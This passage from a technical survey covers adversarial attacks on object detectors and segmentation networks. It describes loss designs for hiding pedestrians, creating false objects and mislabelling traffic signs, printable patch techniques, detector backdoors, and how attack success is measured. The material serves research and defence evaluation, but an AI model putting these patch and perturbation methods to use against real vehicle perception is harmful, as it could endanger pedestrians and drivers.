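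On the COCO images, the best method recovered 12.6 of the roughly 44 points lost to the attack. It made three attacked versions of each image, one per part of the loss, and trained on whichever raised the total loss most. It scored 34.77%, but training on attacks against the total loss scored 34.58%, so focusing on objectness helped very little on these images. On both datasets, the attack still lowered the adversarially trained models' scores by more than half as much as it lowered the ordinary model's.

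### Detectors without an objectness score

Choi and Tian's result applies only to detectors with an objectness score. YOLOv8 and YOLO26 have no such score, so they keep or discard a candidate based only on its class scores. To hide a pedestrian, the attacker has to push every class score of every candidate on that pedestrian below the confidence threshold. Attacking class scores, which worked poorly on YOLOv4, should therefore work well on these models.

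Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, give some support for this. They directly attacked the confidence scores of YOLOv8 and several other detectors, and their best reported success rate with white-box access was 100%.

Transformer-based detectors have neither a dense map of objectness scores nor non-maximum suppression, the two features that many earlier attacks exploit (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026, *Corrupting Attention*).

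AFOG is the closest successor to TOG for detection transformers. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) tests it on twelve of these models. AFOG extends PGD by multiplying the perturbation, pixel by pixel, by an image-sized map that starts at 1 everywhere. It updates both the map and the perturbation with gradients at each step, so the perturbation grows where changes affect the output most. In one example, these places included a patch of sky above a boat.

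For the untargeted goal, Yahn and colleagues push the predicted boxes and classes away from those on the clean image. For hiding, they replace the clean detections with an empty list, as TOG does. For creation, they take all the candidates that the detector would normally discard for low confidence, label each one a certain detection, and push the output towards that list. This turns these candidates into confident false objects, but the attacker does not choose what appears or where.

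Four of the twelve detectors show how the results vary (mAP on COCO, in per cent):

| Detector | No attack | Untargeted | Hiding | Creation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| Deformable-DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DINO with Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |

Hiding lowered the mAP further than the untargeted attack on eleven of the twelve detectors. Every successful hiding perturbation also achieves the untargeted goal, so hiding cannot be the easier of the two. The 18.1% for AlignDETR therefore shows that the untargeted loss works poorly against this detector.

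Jayasundara and colleagues attacked the attention weights inside a transformer, which determine how much each part of the image contributes to the representation of every other part. They selected the positions inside detected boxes and used PGD to push the attention there towards a useless pattern, such as equal weight on everything. Their loss contains no boxes or classes, and the attack is untargeted because any wrong output counts as success.

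With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, the attack by Jayasundara and colleagues reduced DETR-R50's score to 0.97%, compared with 4.1% for AFOG's untargeted version and 39.9% for random noise of the same size. On DINO with Swin-L, the best of the attack's four attention patterns reduced the score to 1.44%. The researchers compare their attack only with AFOG's untargeted version, but AFOG's hiding version reduced the Swin-L score to 2.4%, further than their attack did with equal attention as the pattern (4.73%).

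Yahn and colleagues did not include mislabelling, and no one seems to have published tests of all four goals on YOLO26 or another recent YOLO version. Experiments on current models tend to cover a single goal. For example, *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) describes attacks on YOLO26 and Faster R-CNN that aim only to remove pedestrians. The TOG results from 2020 remain the main reference for chosen-label attacks across several detector families, but they cover models that the field has since replaced.

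### Losses for patches

A patch attack uses the same kinds of loss, but the gradient changes only the pixels of the patch. The attacker usually trains one patch on many images, so that it works on different people and streets, and adds terms that help it survive printing:

```
L_patch = L_goal + λ1 · L_print + λ2 · L_smooth
```

The weights λ1 and λ2 set how much attack strength the attacker gives up for a patch that prints well. Only L_goal depends on whether the attacker wants to hide, create or mislabel an object.

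Most work on patches concerns hiding. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé showed in 2019 that a patch could suppress the detection of people under realistic viewing conditions, as *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) recounts. The simplest loss for this goal is the detector's confidence that there is a person. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, argue that this is not enough, because the other stages of the detector can compensate. Their patch, TriPatch, has three terms for the goal:

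- The confidence term is the average confidence of all "person" candidates above a threshold. Candidates that fall below it drop out of the average, so the pressure moves to those that remain, much as in DAG.
- The box term multiplies each candidate's confidence by its IoU with the real pedestrian. The attacker can lower it by making the detector less certain or by moving the box away.
- The suppression term looks at pairs of confident boxes. It multiplies their two confidences by a penalty that grows with their IoU.

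Yan and colleagues intend the last term to make boxes delete each other during non-maximum suppression, but the formula seems to work against this. For two boxes with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 and an IoU of 0.67, the term is 0.56, and suppression with a threshold of 0.5 would delete one of them. If the boxes move apart until their IoU is 0.1, the term falls to 0.37, but both boxes survive. The term can still help to hide a pedestrian, because it also falls when the confidences fall, and boxes that have drifted far enough no longer match the pedestrian. The output would then contain false boxes beside the missing person, which breaks the preservation requirement.

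*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* describes three widely used techniques for keeping a printed patch effective. The non-printability score penalises colours that are far from any colour a printer can produce. Total variation penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera would blur:

```
TV(δ) = Σ √( (δ[i,j] − δ[i+1,j])² + (δ[i,j] − δ[i,j+1])² )
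```

A pixel of brightness 0.5 with neighbours of 0.9 and 0.2 adds √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5 to this sum, and a pixel that matches its neighbours adds nothing.

The third technique, expectation over transformation, changes how the patch is trained instead of adding a term to the loss. At each step, the attacker applies random transformations to the patch before computing the loss. Typical ranges are rotations of up to 15 degrees either way, scaling from 0.25 to 1.25 and contrast from 0.5 to 1.5. A patch that works at only one angle has a high average loss, so the optimisation moves away from it. However, the patch is not trained to work outside these ranges, for example when viewed at 40 degrees.

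Patches for other goals need a different L_goal. DPatch, one of the patch attacks that Chow and colleagues list, uses a square of about 40 by 40 pixels to make a detector report false objects, at the patch or elsewhere. Mislabelling patches, such as Pavlitska and colleagues' red-to-green patches for traffic lights, have to raise the score of the chosen class while keeping a box on the object. A hiding patch's confidence term would work against this, because the attacker needs the detector to remain confident.

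Hiding also requires the least knowledge of the model. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents a patch attack that needs only the detector's scores, not its gradients. The attack strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and had a substantial, though apparently smaller, effect on the transformer-based YOLOS.

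## How is success against an object detector measured?

The most common score for an attack on a detector is adversarial mAP, the detector's mAP on attacked images. Researchers compare it with the mAP on clean versions of the same images. A large drop shows that the attack damaged the output, but not which goal it achieved.

### What adversarial mAP misses

TOG's hiding, creation and mislabelling attacks all bring mAP close to zero, so mAP does not distinguish between them. Scoring each class separately does not help, since Chow and colleagues found that all three attacks reduced the AP of every class to almost zero on a small YOLOv3 model.

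mAP can also stay high when an attack has worked, because AP depends on the order of the detections and not on the confidence scores themselves. Suppose a detector finds one pedestrian in each of ten images, all with a confidence of 0.9, and an attack lowers all ten scores to 0.1 without moving the boxes or adding new ones. The AP for pedestrians is still 1, unless the evaluator discards such low scores beforehand. A car whose software uses a confidence threshold of 0.3 would miss all ten pedestrians. If the attack instead adds a false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.5 to every image, the AP is also still 1, because the ten real pedestrians all rank above the false ones.

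Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, measured how far mAP and hiding can diverge. They studied backdoors, which an attacker plants during training, but the weakness of the measure is the same for attacks on an untouched model. One of the backdoors they tested, UBA, is meant to make any object disappear when it carries a trigger, here a small blue square. They counted an object as lost if the detector no longer reported its original class with an IoU of at least 0.5. The results on COCO, in per cent, were:

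| Detector with the UBA backdoor | mAP, clean images | mAP, objects with trigger | Objects lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.41 | 3.75 | 44.35 |
| FCOS (one-stage) | 37.59 | 4.89 | 28.65 |
| DINO (transformer) | 41.58 | 0.19 | 97.88 |

Faster R-CNN still detected more than half of the objects with the right class, even though its mAP was only 3.75%. FCOS is a clearer example because its backdoored version worked well on clean images, whereas the backdoor had already cut Faster R-CNN's score on clean images from 37.0% to 20.41%. The share of objects that vanished may be even lower than the share counted as lost, which also includes objects detected with the wrong class.

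Dunnett and colleagues attribute the low mAP to duplicate boxes and to "phantom" boxes near the objects. Part of the gap may also come from the test images, because the mAP test puts a trigger on every object in an image, while the test for lost objects puts it on one object at a time.

### A success rate for each goal

Chow and colleagues defined a separate attack success rate (ASR) for each targeted goal. All three compare the detector's output on the attacked image with its output on the clean image:

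- Hiding: the share of originally detected objects that no remaining box matches.
- Creation: the share of images in which the detector reports more boxes than before.
- Mislabelling: the share of originally detected objects that still have a matching box, now with the class the attacker chose.

R(x) is the list of detections on the clean image x, and R(x') is the list on the attacked image x'. The IoU threshold is t, the number of images is N, and T(c) is the class that the attacker wants for objects of class c. The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if not.

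```
hiding:        Σx Σo∈R(x) 1[ no o'∈R(x') has IoU(o, o') ≥ t ]  /  Σx |R(x)|

creation:      Σx 1[ |R(x')| > |R(x)| ]  /  N

mislabelling:  Σx Σo∈R(x) 1[ some o'∈R(x') has IoU(o, o') ≥ t
                             and class(o') = T(class(o)) ]  /  Σx |R(x)|
```

The hiding formula ignores class, so a stop sign that the detector labels as a speed limit sign still has a matching box and does not count as hidden. This distinguishes hiding from mislabelling, but it can also miss a hidden object. If the detector no longer detects a cyclist, but its box around the bicycle overlaps the cyclist's old box with an IoU of 0.5, the cyclist still counts as detected.

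The creation formula compares only the number of boxes. An attack that erases two cars and adds two false pedestrians leaves the number unchanged, so it counts as a failure. One extra box counts as much as fifty, regardless of class or position, so the formula is unsuitable for measuring attacks meant to create a false pedestrian at a particular spot.

The mislabelling formula requires a box with the chosen class but does not require the original class to disappear, so it can make an attack look more successful than it is. Dunnett and colleagues planted an older backdoor, BadDet, in Faster R-CNN and tested it on photographs of real traffic signs with a physical trigger. The detector reported the attacker's class on 94.06% of the signs but also reported the original class on 99.01%, so almost every sign had two labels.

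To expose such cases, Dunnett and colleagues also report the true detection rate, the share of attacked objects that the detector still finds with their original class. A mislabelling attack needs a high success rate and a low true detection rate. Chen and colleagues addressed the same problem in *ShapeShifter* by requiring the chosen class to have the highest confidence.

Two further measures count errors regardless of the attacker's goal. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) defines them for radar images of ships, but they apply equally to camera images. The false negative rate is the share of real objects that the detector misses, which equals 1 minus recall. False positives per image is the average number of reported boxes in an image that match no real object.

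### Scoring the five outputs

The scene with a stop sign, a pedestrian and two cars shows how these measures differ. In output A the pedestrian is missing, in B the stop sign is labeled "speed limit", and C has an extra pedestrian on an empty part of the road. D is an empty list, and in E two partial boxes replace the pedestrian's single box.

In the table, each output is scored as a test set of one image, with an IoU threshold of 0.5. The mislabelling row is for an attacker who wants the stop sign labelled "speed limit" and has no target class for the other objects. The last row gives the practical attack success rate (PASR), a stricter measure that counts an attack as successful only if there is a pedestrian whom no box touches. The values in that row are based on the assumption that the boxes for the cars and the stop sign don't overlap the pedestrian.

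| Measure | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 0/4 | 3/4 |
| Precision | 3/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | undefined | 3/5 |
| mAP | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 or 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| False positives | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Hiding success rate | 1/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 4/4 | 1/4 |
| Creation success | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Mislabelling success rate | 0/4 | 1/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| PASR success | yes | no | no | yes | no |

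A, B and E have the same recall and the same mAP. In B, the detector still finds the pedestrian correctly, and the error concerns the stop sign. Only A and E change the detection of the pedestrian, and only A removes it completely. An attacker who wanted to hide the pedestrian couldn't tell from a recall of 3/4 whether the attack had worked.

The mAP of C depends on the detector's confidence in the false pedestrian. If that confidence is lower than its confidence in the real one, the mAP stays at 1 despite the attack.

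E counts as a creation success because five boxes are more than four, although nothing appeared on the empty road. It also counts as a hiding success for one object in four, the same rate as A. A paper that reported only these two rates would credit the attack with both hiding a pedestrian and creating a false object, even though the detector still had two "pedestrian" boxes on the person.

Recall and the number of false positives together distinguish all five outputs, though neither does alone. Reporting both improves on mAP and takes little extra work, since evaluation software already counts matched and unmatched boxes. But readers still can't identify the attacker's goal from these two numbers, because two false positives could be two halves of a real pedestrian, as in E, or two people who do not exist.

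### PASR: counting only pedestrians whom no box touches

Split boxes like those in E occur in practice. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a patch on a person's body sometimes left one box on the head and another on the patch and lower body.

Cao and colleagues identify two ways in which mAP exaggerates the success of such patches:

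- Split boxes: several boxes cover parts of one pedestrian, but none reaches an IoU of 0.5. The evaluator counts a missed pedestrian and several false positives, so both recall and precision fall.
- Loose boxes: a single box covers only part of the pedestrian, such as the upper body, and again has an IoU below 0.5. The evaluator counts one missed pedestrian and one false positive.

They argue that in both cases a car would still slow down or stop, because its software has still detected someone. The usual success rate for hiding attacks, the share of real objects without a correct detection, has the same weakness. Extra boxes don't affect it, but the pedestrian still counts as missed.

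Their alternative, PASR, has two steps:

```
pedestrian g is hidden:   IoU(g, b) = 0 for every reported box b
image is a success:       at least one pedestrian in it is hidden

PASR = successful images / images tested
```

The test uses only images in which the detector finds at least one person before the attack, and it puts the patch on every person found. An image of three people counts as a success if the attack hides one of them completely, and as a failure if all three keep a small partial box.

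Cao and colleagues then compared 14 patch attacks. They tested every patch on eight detectors and averaged the results over eight datasets, seven of them from driving. Most of the patches came from training on YOLOv2, so the results on Faster R-CNN measure transfer to another model. A selection of those results, in per cent:

| Patch | mAP (lower = stronger attack) | Share of objects without a correct detection | PASR |
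|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 82.50 | 17.04 | 23.07 |
| AdvPatch (2019) | 74.70 | 24.37 | 31.56 |
| NAP (2021) | 65.01 | 34.42 | 43.06 |
| AdvTshirt (2020) | 62.86 | 36.50 | 44.91 |
| T-SEA (2023) | 53.39 | 32.41 | 26.03 |
| P³A (2025) | 27.00 | 52.55 | 47.46 |

On Faster R-CNN, T-SEA is the second strongest of the 14 attacks by mAP but the weakest by PASR, only three points above a random pattern. It degrades the detector's output considerably but rarely leaves a pedestrian without any box. T-SEA reached a PASR of 67.18% on YOLOv2, the detector used to train it, so the patch can hide people but loses most of this ability when transferred to Faster R-CNN.

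The two rankings are fairly similar apart from the position of T-SEA. AdvTshirt moves from third to second and NAP from fourth to third, while AdvPatch is near the bottom of both. The comparison therefore shows that mAP can be a badly misleading measure of an individual attack, but does not show that this is true for most attacks.

Cao and colleagues designed the loss of their own attack, P³A, with PASR in mind. Many earlier patches lower only the detector's confidence scores. This suppresses the boxes that fit a person well, but boxes that fit badly can remain with moderate confidence, which lowers mAP without hiding the person from the detector.

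P³A takes the ten candidates with the highest confidence for "person" and multiplies each one's confidence by its IoU with the largest pedestrian in the image. The loss is the highest of these products. For example, a candidate with a confidence of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.9 gives 0.72, and one with a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.3 gives 0.27. Training then reduces the first candidate's product, even though the second has the higher confidence.

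Trying to lower only the intersection over union (IoU) did not work in a pilot test. The IoU fell only to about 0.6, and the confidence stayed high enough for the detector to keep reporting the person.

For the second change in P³A, Cao and colleagues placed half of the training images on a larger blank canvas of 1,920 by 1,920 pixels, which keeps each person the same size in pixels but makes them a smaller part of the image. They did this because photographs in the usual training set for such patches are about 600 pixels wide, while driving datasets have images of 1,200 to 1,920 pixels in which pedestrians take up a much smaller share.

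A P³A patch trained on YOLOv2 also worked to some extent on newer detectors, with a PASR of 37.78% on YOLOv8, 42.16% on the transformer-based RT-DETRv2 and 45.12% on YOLO11. T-SEA scored between 4 and 9 percentage points lower on each. The figures for random patterns cover only the eight older detectors, so it is unclear how much of these rates comes from simply covering part of a person's body.

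P³A can do better than T-SEA by mAP but worse by PASR. On COCO photographs, with YOLOv3 as the training model and results averaged over seven other detectors, P³A reduced mAP to 24.27%, while T-SEA reduced it to 47.77%. However, P³A had a PASR of 31.62%, compared with 38.88% for T-SEA, which means that P³A hid a pedestrian in fewer images.

### How well PASR reflects danger

PASR is based on the assumption that a car will react to any overlap, however small. If a pedestrian's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, a predicted box that covers only a 10 by 10 pixel corner of it has an IoU of 0.005. The attack still counts as a failure under PASR, although such a box may give the car little useful information.

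Even a larger partial box can mislead the car. If the software estimates distance from the height of the box, a box around the upper half of a pedestrian makes them seem twice as far away. Assion and colleagues listed shrinking pedestrians as an attack goal for this reason. Such an attack might delay braking, but PASR would not count it as a success.

Cao and colleagues defend the strict rule by citing safety regulations, such as the US standard for automatic emergency braking, which requires cars to pass every mandated pedestrian test. This supports treating even one missed pedestrian as unacceptable, but it does not show that a car brakes for any overlapping box, because such tests measure the braking itself. In their own road test, they recorded how long a person stayed undetected as a car approached, but the detectors did not control the car.

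In other respects PASR overstates the attacker's success. It weights every pedestrian equally, so hiding someone on a distant pavement counts as much as hiding someone in front of the car. It also rises with the number of people in the image. If each pedestrian has an independent 10% chance of vanishing, the attack succeeds on 10% of images with one pedestrian but 41% of images with five (1 − 0.9⁵).

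This helps to explain why random patterns scored between 16% and 23% on the eight detectors. On Faster R-CNN, 17.04% of people lacked a correct detection, but the PASR was 23.07%. The PASR is higher, even though its test for each person is stricter, because a whole image counts as a success if one person in it is hidden. A PASR of 30% is therefore a much weaker result than it appears, and the random-pattern score is a better baseline than zero.

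PASR is not a useful measure of creation attacks. Output C counts as a failure because the real pedestrian still has a box, even though the car may brake for the false one. An attack that fills the image with false boxes would score especially badly, since every real pedestrian would probably overlap at least one of them. The formula also does not specify the class of the overlapping box. Taken literally, it does not count a pedestrian as hidden if the detector labels them as a traffic cone, or if they overlap only with the box of a parked car.

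### AdROD: counting every failure on a real object

Researchers who test a defence may prefer a broader definition of success, so that they do not overlook failures. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, count an attack on an object as successful if any of three things happens:

- No reported box overlaps the object.
- The detector gives the object a wrong class.
- The box fits the object poorly, which means a low IoU.

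For an attack on the pedestrian, outputs A, D and E count as successes, whereas PASR excludes E. For an attack on the stop sign, B and D count. C never counts, because Wu and colleagues consider only attacks on objects that exist. Their success rate is the share of video frames in which the attack succeeds, and it doesn't distinguish between the three failures. A rate of 70% could mean that the detector missed the stop sign in 70% of the frames, or that it detected the sign in every frame but drew a poor box in 70% of them.

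AdROD, the defence tested with this measure, makes it hard for an attacker to know which detector will be running. For every frame, a HyperNetwork (a neural network that generates weights for another network) turns random numbers into small changes to a detector's weights, which gives up to ten different detectors. Each detector receives its own version of the image, with the pixels shuffled inside 4 by 4 blocks. A patch optimised for one detector should then work less well on the others.

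Wu and colleagues tested these components with SysAdv, a patch attack on stop signs. They combined the ten detectors by keeping every box that any of them reported:

| Detector | Attack success rate (%) | mAP on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLO | 72.8 | 56.2 |
| Ordinary YOLO with shuffled pixels | 83.4 | 13.2 |
| Varied weights only | 61.3 | 54.4 |
| Shuffled pixels only, with retraining | 49.8 | 47.6 |
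| Both | 19.5 | 42.4 |

Together, the two components cut the success rate by almost three quarters, but the mAP on clean images fell by nearly 14 points. The success rate alone does not reflect that drop. Keeping every box from ten detectors makes it more likely that one of them finds the stop sign, but it also keeps more false detections, which a measure limited to real objects does not count.

AdROD-I, a more selective version, keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5 and, from the less confident ones, only the ten on which the detectors disagree most. It then merges them with the ordinary detector's output. Wu and colleagues report that this raised the clean mAP to 54.1% without weakening the defence. However, running ten detectors on every frame limited the speed to 5.4 frames per second on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small embedded computer.

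AdROD-II normally runs only the ordinary detector and starts the others when an object it has been tracking disappears suddenly and stays missing for more than three frames. It processed 68.7 frames per second without an attack and 13.9 on average during one. In outdoor tests, the attack succeeded in 5.8% of frames, which is not directly comparable with the 19.5% in the table because the test conditions differed. AdROD-II has to detect an object at least once before it can identify that object as missing.

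A success rate can also include objects that the detector would have missed without the attack. In the second row of the table, shuffling the pixels without retraining the detector raised the attack's success rate from 72.8% to 83.4%. However, the detector's mAP on clean images was only 13.2%, so it would probably have missed many of these stop signs without any patch. A success rate is easier to interpret next to the failure rate on the same images without the attack.

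### What a paper has to state

The same attack can have very different success rates depending on the denominator. Suppose a scene contains 100 pedestrians and the detector finds 80 of them before the attack. The attacker puts patches on 25 of those 80 and hides 20 of the 25. The false negative rate is then 40/100 = 40%, although the detector had already missed half of those 40 pedestrians before the attack. Chow and colleagues' hiding rate, which divides by the number of objects detected in the clean images, is 20/80 = 25%. As a share of the attacked pedestrians, the success rate is 20/25 = 80%.

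The IoU threshold determines how closely a remaining box must fit the pedestrian in output E for the pedestrian to count as detected rather than hidden. Dunnett and colleagues varied the threshold for their mislabelling backdoor and found that the success rate and true detection rate were stable from 0.5 to 0.8. They did not test thresholds below 0.5, where split and loose boxes start to count as detections. For hiding attacks, results at a low threshold such as 0.1 would show how many "hidden" objects still have a partial box.

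A success rate also depends on the confidence threshold, unlike mAP, which covers a range of thresholds. Wu and colleagues use 0.3. If an attack lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.80 to 0.28, the pedestrian is hidden at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.25. A lower threshold makes it harder to hide real objects and easier to create false ones, so an evaluator could make both attacks look stronger than they would be against a single working system by choosing a different threshold for each.

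An attack's success rate can depend on whether a paper counts objects or images, especially in crowded scenes. If 100 images each show five pedestrians and the attack hides one in each image, it succeeds on 20% of the objects but 100% of the images. For video, a paper may count frames, and then it also matters whether the failures are consecutive, since a car can recover from a single missed frame.

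A paper on mislabelling attacks has to specify whether any wrong class counts as success or only the class the attacker chose. Suppose an attacker wants a detector to label ten stop signs as "speed limit", and it labels six as "speed limit", three as "yield" and one as "stop". The success rate is 90% by the first rule and 60% by the second, and only the 60% is a target success rate. The detector may also have kept a "stop" label on some of those six signs, which the 60% does not show.

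## How are attacks on semantic segmentation built for each goal?

A segmentation model classifies each pixel and has no objectness score, candidate boxes or non-maximum suppression to exploit. An attacker can therefore keep the PGD step used against image classifiers and replace the loss on one label with the sum of the losses on all pixels. However, one perturbation has to change up to two million labels at once. Each label depends on a large area of the image, and the areas for neighbouring pixels overlap, so a change that flips one pixel's label may restore another's. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes this as competition between pixels. The problem does not arise with image classifiers because they output only one label per image.

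### How wrong pixels dominate the sum

Untargeted PGD raises the summed cross-entropy loss. This loss has no upper limit, so the attack can keep raising it at pixels that are already misclassified, which gains the attacker nothing.

These pixels also have the most influence on the next step. If the model gives a pixel's true class a probability of p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for that class has a size of 1 − p. The size is 0.10 for a pixel that the model still labels correctly with p = 0.90, and 0.99 for one that it already mislabels with p = 0.01. The mislabelled pixel therefore has about ten times as much influence on the shared perturbation.

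In *CosPGD*, Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) ran PGD with a budget of 8/255 against DeepLabV3, a segmentation network, on PASCAL VOC images. Ten steps lowered the mIoU from 76.17% to 7.02%, and 100 steps lowered it only to 7.01%. In one of their examples, the attacked network gave most of the image a single label, including one region where that label was correct.

### DAG: dropping the pixels that are already wrong

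DAG gives every proposal of a two-stage detector a wrong label. It is easier to apply to segmentation models, because the set of pixels does not change during the attack. Xie and colleagues use the same method as for detectors, but with pixels in place of proposals and a limit of 200 rounds instead of 150. Pixels that already have a wrong label are left out of the summed loss, so they cannot dominate it.

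DAG uses raw scores instead of cross-entropy, so a pixel that the model labels with high confidence influences the perturbation as much as one it labels with low confidence.

On PASCAL VOC, DAG reduced the mIoU of FCN-VGG, an early segmentation network, from 65.49% to 4.09% after an average of 54 rounds. Much of the remaining 4% may come from the background, which is one of the dataset's 21 segmentation classes, because Xie and colleagues did not attack background pixels. For example, an IoU of 84% for background and 0% for every other class would give an mIoU of 4%.

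The perturbations worked less well on other networks. Those computed on FCN-VGG lowered the mIoU of a DeepLab network with the same VGG backbone from 70.72% to 45.16%. They lowered the mIoU of a DeepLab network with a ResNet-101 backbone only from 76.11% to 73.98%.

### SegPGD and CosPGD: reweighting the pixels

An attack that considers only the correct pixels has less and less to work with as their number falls, and nothing holds the other pixels at their wrong labels. SegPGD, which Gu and colleagues published in 2022, therefore keeps both groups in the loss but gives them different weights. CosPGD replaces the two weights with a continuous one. Both attacks raise their loss with the usual PGD step:

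```
PGD:     Σi L_i

SegPGD:  (1 − λ) · Σ(correct pixels) L_i  +  λ · Σ(wrong pixels) L_i

CosPGD:  Σi cos(p_i, y_i) · L_i
```

L_i is the cross-entropy loss at pixel i. In SegPGD, λ starts low and rises to about 1/2 by the end of the attack. At 1/2, both groups count equally and SegPGD takes the same steps as PGD.

In CosPGD, p_i is the list of class probabilities at pixel i, and y_i is a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. Their cosine similarity is the probability of the true class divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. It is close to 1 for a confident correct prediction and close to 0 for a confident wrong one.

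The table applies the formulas to the two pixels from the earlier example. It assumes three classes whose probabilities, with the true class first, are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 at the correctly classified pixel and 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04 at the misclassified one. The pull is the weight multiplied by 1 − p, with the weight held fixed during the step.

| Attack | Weight of correct pixel | Weight of wrong pixel | Pull of correct pixel | Pull of wrong pixel |
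|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| SegPGD, λ = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| CosPGD | 0.997 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

SegPGD with this λ makes the two pixels about equally influential, whereas CosPGD makes the correct pixel roughly ten times as influential as the wrong one.

Agnihotri and colleagues argue that SegPGD's abrupt switch between weights is another weakness. Suppose a pixel's true class has a probability of 0.41 and the next most likely class has 0.40. With λ = 0.1, SegPGD gives the pixel a weight of 0.9, but if the two probabilities swap, the weight drops to 0.1. CosPGD's weight changes only from 0.68 to 0.66. The researchers found that over 100 steps, CosPGD's gradients changed direction less often than those of the other two attacks.

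The three attacks had the following effect on two networks, again on PASCAL VOC with a budget of 8/255 (mIoU in per cent; without an attack, DeepLabV3 scores 76.17% and PSPNet 76.78%):

| Network | Steps | PGD | SegPGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | 3 | 10.69 | 6.76 | 4.44 |
| DeepLabV3 | 10 | 7.02 | 3.84 | 0.69 |
| DeepLabV3 | 100 | 7.01 | 2.15 | 0.005 |
| PSPNet | 3 | 13.79 | 9.19 | 7.03 |
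| PSPNet | 10 | 5.44 | 2.72 | 0.41 |
| PSPNet | 100 | 3.72 | 0.83 | 0.0002 |

CosPGD was also the strongest of the three when Agnihotri and colleagues attacked a U-Net on Cityscapes. But even plain PGD makes the output of an undefended network almost useless, so the stronger attacks mainly remove what little accuracy is left.

A weak attack can make adversarially trained networks look safer than they are, so the choice of attack could matter more for them. CosPGD's lead over SegPGD is smaller on these networks, though, and sometimes disappears. Agnihotri and colleagues tested a UPerNet that other researchers had trained to withstand a budget of 4/255. At a budget of 8/255, CosPGD cut mIoU to 43.73% after ten steps, compared with 44.46% for SegPGD. After 300 steps SegPGD was ahead, at 38.69% compared with 39.52% for CosPGD. CosPGD's advantage on this network is therefore mostly speed, although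 at 16/255 it still led after 300 steps, at 2.90% compared with 3.36%.

Agnihotri and colleagues also found an error in the published code of an earlier defence for PSPNet. The attack in that code assumed pixel values between 0 and 1, but the images used values from 0 to 255, so the reported robustness was wrong. With the error corrected, ten steps of CosPGD reduced the score of the better of the two defended versions from 75.98% to 23.04%, and that of the undefended network from 76.90% to 0.13%.

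### Reweighting for a chosen label

In a targeted attack, the pixels that need the least attention are those that already have the chosen label. CosPGD therefore reverses the weight and lowers the loss, where t_i is the label the attacker wants at pixel i:

```
x_new = Π( x_old − α · sign( ∇x Σi (1 − cos(p_i, t_i)) · L(p_i, t_i) ) )
```

A pixel whose chosen label has a probability of 0.90 now gets a weight of about 0.003, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets about 0.99. If the chosen label's probability starts to fall at a finished pixel, the pixel's weight rises again.

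Agnihotri and colleagues tested the targeted version of CosPGD on optical flow, the estimated movement of each pixel between two video frames, using a target in which nothing moves. Their segmentation experiments were untargeted. After three steps on KITTI street scenes, the predicted motion was on average 20.6 pixels from the target with CosPGD and 20.7 with PGD. After 40 steps, the distances were 4.8 and 7.3 pixels. This suggests that CosPGD's reweighting helps an attack reach a target across the whole image, but the result may differ for segmentation label maps.

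### A static target: one street scene for every image

Metzen and colleagues had already made targeted attacks on label maps in 2017. They used a simpler rule for finished pixels, setting a pixel's loss to zero once the model gave the chosen label a probability above 0.75.

They attacked FCN-8s, a network with an mIoU of 64.8% on Cityscapes, using images reduced to 1024 by 512 pixels. Instead of a new perturbation for each image, they looked for a universal one that works on any image, including images the attacker has never seen. For a static target, the procedure is as follows:

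1. The attacker picks one label map as the target for all images. Metzen and colleagues used the hand-drawn map of a street in Mönchengladbach.
2. The attacker adds the current perturbation, which starts at zero, to each of the 2,975 training images and computes the loss between the model's output and the target map.
3. The attacker averages the gradients over all the images.
4. Every value in the perturbation moves by 1, on the scale from 0 to 255, in the direction that lowers the loss. The attacker then clips any value that exceeds the budget.
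5. After 60 rounds of steps 2 to 4, the attacker adds the finished perturbation to new images without any further computation.

The success rate is the share of pixels whose predicted label matches the target map. On 500 validation images, it was 60.9% with a perturbation budget of 2 out of 255, 80.3% with 5, 91.0% with 10 and 96.3% with 20. The rates on the training images were at most two percentage points higher, so the perturbation worked nearly as well on new images.

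The lower rates are partly due to the similarity of street scenes. Road usually fills the bottom of the image and buildings the sides, so the segmentation map of an unrelated street would match the target at many pixels without any attack. Metzen and colleagues do not report this baseline, so it is hard to judge how much of the 60.9% comes from the perturbation. The 91.0% is more convincing because their example images show the target street in place of very different scenes.

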